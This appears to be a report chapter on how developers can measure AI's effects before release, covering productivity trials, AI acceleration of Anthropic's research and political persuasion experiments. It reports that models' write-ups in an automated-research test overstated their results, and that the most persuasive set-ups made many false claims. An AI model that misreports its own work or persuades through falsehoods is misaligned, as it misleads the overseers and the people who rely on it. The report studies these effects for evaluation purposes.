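These tests are the best leading indicators of labour substitution available to a developer before release, provided that people grade them. They are more useful for showing which work to watch than for predicting how many workers a model will replace. A low score is reassuring only briefly, since the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and better instructions alone raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five percentage points. A high score is a good reason to study an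 occupation more closely, especially to measure how long its workers take to check the model's output.

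## Productivity experiments with workers

A productivity experiment measures how much faster or better people work when they have a model. Because it times the whole job, the result includes the time people spend checking and correcting the model's output. The method is the same as in the biology trials, and a developer could use it before release. Outside testers already get early access. For example, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. That is enough time to test tasks lasting a few hours, but not to watch a team change how it works. The harder problem lately has been finding people willing to work without AI.

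### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 programmers who contribute to open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code.

The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, at about two hours each. Randomising tasks instead of people let METR compare each developer's work under both conditions, so a small group could still give a useful result. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5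 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any changes a reviewer asked for, so time spent fixing sloppy code was counted.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% slower. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

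With a 19% slowdown, a job that takes two hours by hand would take about 143 minutes. A developer who spent those 143 minutes and believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would have to think the job takes about three hours by hand. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

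Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster.

Other experiments had found large gains. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), programmers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant, and 4,867 developers at three large companies completed 26% more tasks, with less experienced developers gaining the most. These results are compatible with METR's, because someone who has known a codebase for five years has less to gain from a model that has never seen it. Becker and colleagues also point out that the number of completed tasks can rise because people split their work into smaller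 pieces.

The tools have changed so much that the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. But users' impressions of their speed differed from the measured result by almost 40 percentage points, which is still a reason to distrust any estimate that relies on such impressions.

### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's effect. They estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

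The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. With AI, all ten take 15.2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 24%. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. Randomisation can't fix this, because the omitted tasks are missing from both groups.

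METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Becker and colleagues think higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the lower pay probably contributed.

Task times had also become unreliable, because by late 2025 many developers would start an AI agent on one job and work on something else while it ran. If a developer supervises two agents for an hour and records an hour for each job, the trial counts that hour twice.

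Becker and colleagues concluded that AI probably sped up these developers and that their figures were likely a lower bound, because the trial had lost the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. This loss made the trial less informative as AI became more useful. The biology trials largely avoided this problem because their participants were novices, who had no established way of working to give up.

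Researchers can still keep a control group from using AI when the task is short and the participants have nothing else at stake. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online, with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's performance and closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. But few employers would learn much about their own staff from one online exercise.

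### Measuring without a control group

METR has since tried cheaper methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown in a different group.

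METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with the coding agent Claude Code. METR used a language model to estimate how long each job would have taken by hand, then compared this with the time people spent. The work would have taken an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as long by hand. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The person with the largest estimated saving also ran the most agents at once, which suggests that trials limited to one job at a time may miss part of the benefit.

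The difference between speed and value has a mathematical explanation, which METR (2026) sets out in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. Suppose an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, at one hour each, and half on code changes, at five hours each. AI then cuts a code change to one hour, and the engineer still divides the day equally:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
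| Code changes per day | 0.8 | 4 |

The old workload now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer does it 1.67 times as fast. The new workload takes 8 hours but would have taken 24 without AI, a speed-up of 3 times. To compare the value of the two days, METR assumes that documents and code changes complement each other:

value = √(documents × code changes)

By this measure, value rises by a factor of 2.24, from 1.79 to 4. If people choose their tasks sensibly, the gain in value always lies between the speed-up on the old work and the speed-up on the new. A trial that uses only traditional tasks will therefore understate the benefit, and a survey about speed will overstate it. But choosing sensibly requires knowing where AI helps, and the developers in the 2025 trial were badly wrong about that.

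METR's November 2026 pilot got around the lack of a no-AI control group by comparing people using one AI model with people using another. METR randomly assigned participants Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

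A developer could run the same experiment before release, comparing its new model with the best one already available, or with the best existing open model if the new one is open-weight. This would measure what the release adds, which is more relevant to the decision than the total effect of AI. But the pilot used only one task, with an easily measured result, so the 1.8 shouldn't be applied to research in general.

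### Predicting speed from training compute

The economist Ali Merali has tried to forecast productivity from training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers know this amount before release, so if it had a stable relationship with workers' speed, they could predict a model's effect on that speed without running a new trial.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment with 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali assigned them one of 13 language models or no AI, and they translated short texts that took about ten minutes by hand. More experienced translators graded the results. Access to any model cut the average time by 31%. Among the models, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, by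 16.1%. The time saving per tenfold increase was 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones.

Merali (2025) repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes. Each year of model progress cut completion time by 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%, but this estimate was not statistically significant (P ≈ 0.31). If it is right, a model trained with 70 times as much compute, roughly the step between numbered GPT generations, would save these professionals about 11% of their time, compared with 23% for translators. A developer would therefore need a separate estimate for each occupation.

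People using better models did not produce better finished work either. On analytical tasks, the strongest models working alone earned grades of 5 to 6 out of 7, but people using them averaged about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker models. People improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. If this is typical, models could score higher on a test like GDPval without improving the quality of an office's work until managers let staff use the drafts unedited.

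Participants used a simple chatbot with little access to other software. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, the yearly improvement was 4.8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In METR's pilot, people needed 45% less time with Fable 5 than with a model only months older. The tasks are too different to compare the two results directly, but a trend measured on chatbots is a poor basis for forecasting the effect of agents.

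Merali also extrapolates the results to a 20% rise in American productivity over ten years, using Acemoglu's formula from earlier:

19.9% of tasks × 175% productivity gain × 57% labour share ≈ 20%

This estimate is much too high. It leaves out the adoption term, in effect assuming that firms use AI for every task it could affect. It also uses a productivity gain where Acemoglu uses a cost saving, which can never exceed 100%. Producing 175% more per hour saves about 64% of the labour, which gives 7% in the formula. Including Acemoglu's adoption term of 23% lowers the result to below 2%. The experiments can improve the estimate of the saving per task, but not of the adoption term.

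### Beyond one worker and one task

Even a perfect trial would only establish how much a model helped certain people with certain tasks at one time. The result also depends on which outcome the experimenter chooses to measure. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved interactions with customers but not how well staff resolved customers' problems.

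People may need months to learn when to trust a model and which jobs to give it. METR's 2025 trial found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is only about a week of full-time work. Over a longer period, people may also take on work they couldn't do before. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses 28 months of public code to study changes in which programming languages developers use. A trial with a fixed task would miss such changes.

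An individual's gain can also create work for colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output or employment. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes went back for revision. A trial that timed only the programmers would have counted the time they saved but missed the reviewers' extra hours. Firms might later remove this bottleneck by reorganising or automating reviews, and a short trial would miss that as well.

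A trial of individuals also leaves out competition. Merali's translators earned more per minute because the experiment paid a fixed amount for each task. That gain could disappear once their rivals had the model too, as in the earlier example of freelance translators.

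## Measuring research acceleration inside AI companies

An AI developer is the first user of its own models, and its research mainly produces another model, which it can test. If a new model makes its researchers faster, the developer starts to gain on its rivals before anyone else has the model. Outsiders may learn of this months later, or never if the company doesn't release the model. But early internal use also lets the developer measure the effect in a real organisation before it decides on a release.

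### What developers see in their own staff's work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a graph of the code each person at the company contributes, which marks the date staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release date. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

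Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), giving his own view and not METR's, tried to estimate the gain. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, AI doesn't help with the other half, and the two kinds of work complement each other as the documents and code changes do in METR's example, the value of a researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

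AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. His central estimate, for the effect of coding agents alone, is about 2.5 times.

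AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up the improvement of a company's models by less than 2.5 times. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the speed of AI research rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. By that estimate, making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would require making researchers 3.52 times as fast.

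### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

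A threshold for research acceleration measures an effect that is already under way. A tester can score a model's answers to virology questions as soon as its training ends. To test whether the model accelerates research, the company's researchers have to use it, put the resulting ideas into another model, and finish training that model before scoring it. The blogger dprkay guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that improvements to pretraining, the long first stage of training, take three to six months to show up. By then, the company may have released the model that helped produce them.

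The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast instead, but even well-informed forecasts have been poor. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's later findings.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied on asking staff. It argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had already done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule this out, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

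METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious faults in Anthropic's staff survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "<50% chance", so even if every employee chose it, the result couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance. METR also thought the framing might lead staff to understate the model's abilities, because the question appeared in a table of capabilities that Anthropic didn't expect to see within three months.

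Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked only those five what they had meant. One never answered the question directly, and METR pointed out that Anthropic at first counted this as a "no".

METR also objected to the question itself. AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress could then be far faster without any researcher losing their job.

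METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use before release.

By August, Anthropic was less confident in its estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, because its task-based tests no longer captured improvements, according to Benzinga (2026). In its public risk report, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. METR read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this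 factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate. Anthropic's public wording was therefore defensible, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR judged the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

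### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on November 5, 2026, together with a much larger assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

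For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Evaluators usually get much less than this before a release.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On METR's graph, the index now rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. METR's main estimate of the acceleration implies that it previously rose by about 15 points a year.

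| Basis of the estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes largely from assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Suppose a new model solves 20 problems that its predecessor failed. A small improvement would be enough if all 20 were only slightly too hard for the predecessor, but the new model must be much better if some were extremely hard. The raw results are the same in both cases, so whoever builds the index has to assume how hard the problems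 are. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could fit a simpler explanation, in which capabilities jumped once with Mythos and then improved at the old rate. The newer unreleased models make that explanation harder to maintain, and the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. Outsiders who saw only public launches would have missed some of the best evidence. METR placed each unreleased model on the graph at the date when most employees got access to it.

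METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and mean that 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals, which would mean that 1.4 is too low.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, and 1.8 times as fast with AI's contribution alone. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This seems a fair reading if AI only needs to be the plausible main cause. It is less certain that the policy's first condition holds, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before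 AI helped much, and METR's baseline may include an unusually slow period for Anthropic.

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

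Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it will apply to almost any good evidence about research acceleration, because a convincing explanation of how a company doubled its pace would also help its competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. To make this easier, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

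### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates this speedup in three steps.

She begins with the two sources of a model's capabilities, which are training compute and better algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same hardware, so their effect multiplies that of the compute. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions add up. Let *c* be the yearly progress that comes from compute and *a* the yearly progress from algorithms, so total progress is *c* + *a*. If the total doubles but *c* stays the same, algorithms have to supply the difference:

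2(*c* + *a*) − *c* = *c* + 2*a*

Dividing by the old rate, *a*, shows how much faster algorithms must improve:

2 + *c*/*a*

If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must now be 3 times as fast as before. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the estimate of 3 times falls to 2.6.

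The next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster helps them only partly. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power representing its importance:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^*w* × computing^(1 − *w*)

If labour and computing count equally, *w* is 0.5. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up if computing for experiments stays the same, so algorithmic progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

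Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Each new improvement takes more work than the last, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, AI may need to help about 10 times as much as it does today, though she stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

A tenfold increase here means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passes. This differs from having a team ten times as large, because extra people get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* presents the same idea as a choice for the employer. If AI speeds up labour fourfold, the company would be equally content to keep AI or to lose it altogether and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

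Cotra's result depends heavily on the weight given to computing. The table repeats her second step with other weights. The first row uses Greenblatt's estimate, which Kwa applied to AI research as a whole.

| Weight of labour | Weight of computing | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
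| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.7 times | 15.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 10 times | 39 times |

In the bottom row, AI would have to make researchers up to 39 times as fast, even before the easy discoveries ran out. That is hard to believe of a company where people still hold meetings and wait for training runs. Someone who thinks computing matters this much has more reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling than to believe in a 39-fold speed-up.

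Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This agreement is only weak evidence for her figure, because staff voted with emoji, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and people in METR's own trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them. In a staff survey in March, the median estimate had been 4 times as fast, but Redwood Research thought a speedup that large, as its thought experiment defines it, was very unlikely.

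Doing research work 12 times as fast might only double the rate of AI progress. If labour and computing have equal weight in research, 12 times the labour makes algorithms improve √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. If algorithms previously supplied half of all progress, total progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast. With a weight of 0.7 on computing, it would become only about 1.6 times as fast.

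The calculation matters for strategic advantage because research acceleration can compound. A better model speeds up work on its successor, which may speed up work on the model after that, so a small lead could grow. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. But the diminishing returns that push Cotra's estimate up to 10 also count against the extrapolation.

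### Models that can't do the research alone

AI looks much less impressive in tests of whether it can do research by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which a model must invent a new training method as good as one people recently published. The model must not have seen the published method, which in this case was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, where an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

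The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain in performance, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Evaluators therefore need a new discovery for each generation of models. The standard is also demanding because the human method worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers with the same budget might not have matched it.

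Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Neither study contradicts METR, which agrees that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw only "signs of life" that this might come soon. Most of the acceleration seems to come from people working with AI. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. A model can help in this way without contributing any good ideas, so a developer that relied on a test like InnovationEval before release could see a score of 2% and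 miss a doubling in its own pace.

The two studies cast some doubt on Cotra's tenfold figure, though. If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time choosing ideas and judging results, and AI doesn't help with that part, the bottleneck formula limits their speed-up to five times. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if that part took no more than a tenth of their time. Researchers might avoid this limit by running many small experiments instead of choosing carefully among them, but that would require more computing power.

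### Separating AI's contribution from everything else

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This matters because Mythos could simply have been a bigger model. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a one-off jump with Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which would still be a real acceleration, but a smaller one. He suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and doubled the old rate only recently.

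Computing power matters for experiments as well as for training. If a company moves hardware from other work to improving its models, progress will speed up without any help from AI. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

Hiring is harder to rule out. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, two mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so hiring explains an acceleration only if the number or quality of new researchers rose faster than before. Cotra's formula, with equal weights, also suggests that doubling the research staff would make algorithms improve at most 1.41 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, that would speed up total progress by about a fifth. To double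 the speed of total progress through hiring alone, Anthropic would have needed several times as many researchers as it would have had at its previous rate of growth.

A change in training methods is a more serious rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, responds to METR's findings by comparing developers. OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and began large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with the speedup, since they weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same benefit from the same methods a year later.

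Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis supports part of this argument, because it found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It believes AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

The shape of the progress curve may not show whether AI is speeding up research. A new training method could raise the rate of progress once and leave it there. Growing help from AI might bend the curve further upward, but it could also produce a straight line if discoveries get harder at the same time. It would be better to compare companies that use similar training methods but give their researchers different amounts of AI assistance, which would also help show whether any company has gained an advantage. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI and Anthropic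 have each doubled their pace once, and Anthropic's later doubling mainly let it catch up.

Finally, an index can rise faster than the models become useful. AECI covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of its benchmarks. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, one of the four measures it examined. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

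A developer could measure AI's contribution more directly by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others the previous one. But Anthropic's teams work on the same models, so a discovery by one team would soon help the others and hide part of the difference. The company would also have to slow down some of its own researchers while competing with other developers.

As a less demanding approach, METR has recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on each research input over time. An evaluator could then estimate how much progress is not explained by computing and staff. That remainder would still reflect luck and good human ideas as well as AI, but outsiders would at least have numbers to debate. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but they are among the evidence it could not publish.

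## Political and state power

Persuasion in conversation is the kind of political leverage that developers can test most easily before release. An experimenter asks people what they think of a policy, has a model argue with them for a few minutes and asks again, then compares the change with that in a control group. The experiment can be done in days and gives a numerical estimate of the model's effect on opinion. Using that estimate to predict the effect on an election is much harder, and predicting the effect on a government's power over its own people or other states is harder still.

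### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the model moved people 9.4 points further than the control group. The team estimated that a model using every method they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

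Telling models to fill the conversation with information helped most, making them 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Model size mattered less. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-ups were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

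The team also trained a separate model to choose each of the chatbot's replies from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer that tested only the original small model would have recorded the lower figure, and others could have raised it after release.

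*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) is about candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point preference scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. The outlet puts this at roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising.

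In Canada and Poland, people who had talked with a model supporting one of the main candidates were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for that candidate than people who had talked with a model supporting the rival. In the US, the difference was 2 to 3 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that the shift in support reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most people had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. A single figure for a model's persuasiveness therefore means little unless the developer also says what the conversations were about.

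People also drift back towards their old opinions. In the UK experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues reported that slightly more than a third of the American effect lasted for over a month, but response errors could have inflated this estimate. They tested whether people whose answers had changed during the conversation still held their new position later. Someone who meant 50 but first clicked 40 by mistake, then answered 50 twice, would appear to have been lastingly persuaded. When the team compared the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up, about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, and this remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

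*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has a longer follow-up and compares models with skilled persuaders, including world debating champions and professional canvassers. The models beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. This advantage seems to come from the volume of text the models produce. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. If a third of an effect lasts for a month, much less will last until an election the following year.

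Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the eight strategies tested, giving people information about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures. The strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so a link between opinions and actions would have been hard to detect. Still, a developer that ranks its models by how much they change opinions can't assume that the ranking holds for behaviour.

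### From opinions to votes

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, and 2% of them have a conversation with a model that supports one candidate. The conversation makes them 3 percentage points more likely to choose that candidate, and a third of the shift lasts until election day:

10,000,000 × 2% × 3% × 1/3 = 2,000 votes

If all 2,000 people would otherwise have voted for the main rival, the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.04% of the total. That would decide only a very close election, and the rival's campaign could offset it by using the same model.

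A pre-release test measures the 3-point shift. It can also measure how much of the shift lasts, but only if the developer contacts the participants again a month or more later. The size of the electorate is public. The test does not measure the 2%, because that depends on who deploys the model and whether voters want to discuss politics with it. Persuasion experiments usually don't show whether people would choose to have the conversation, because they pay participants to have it.

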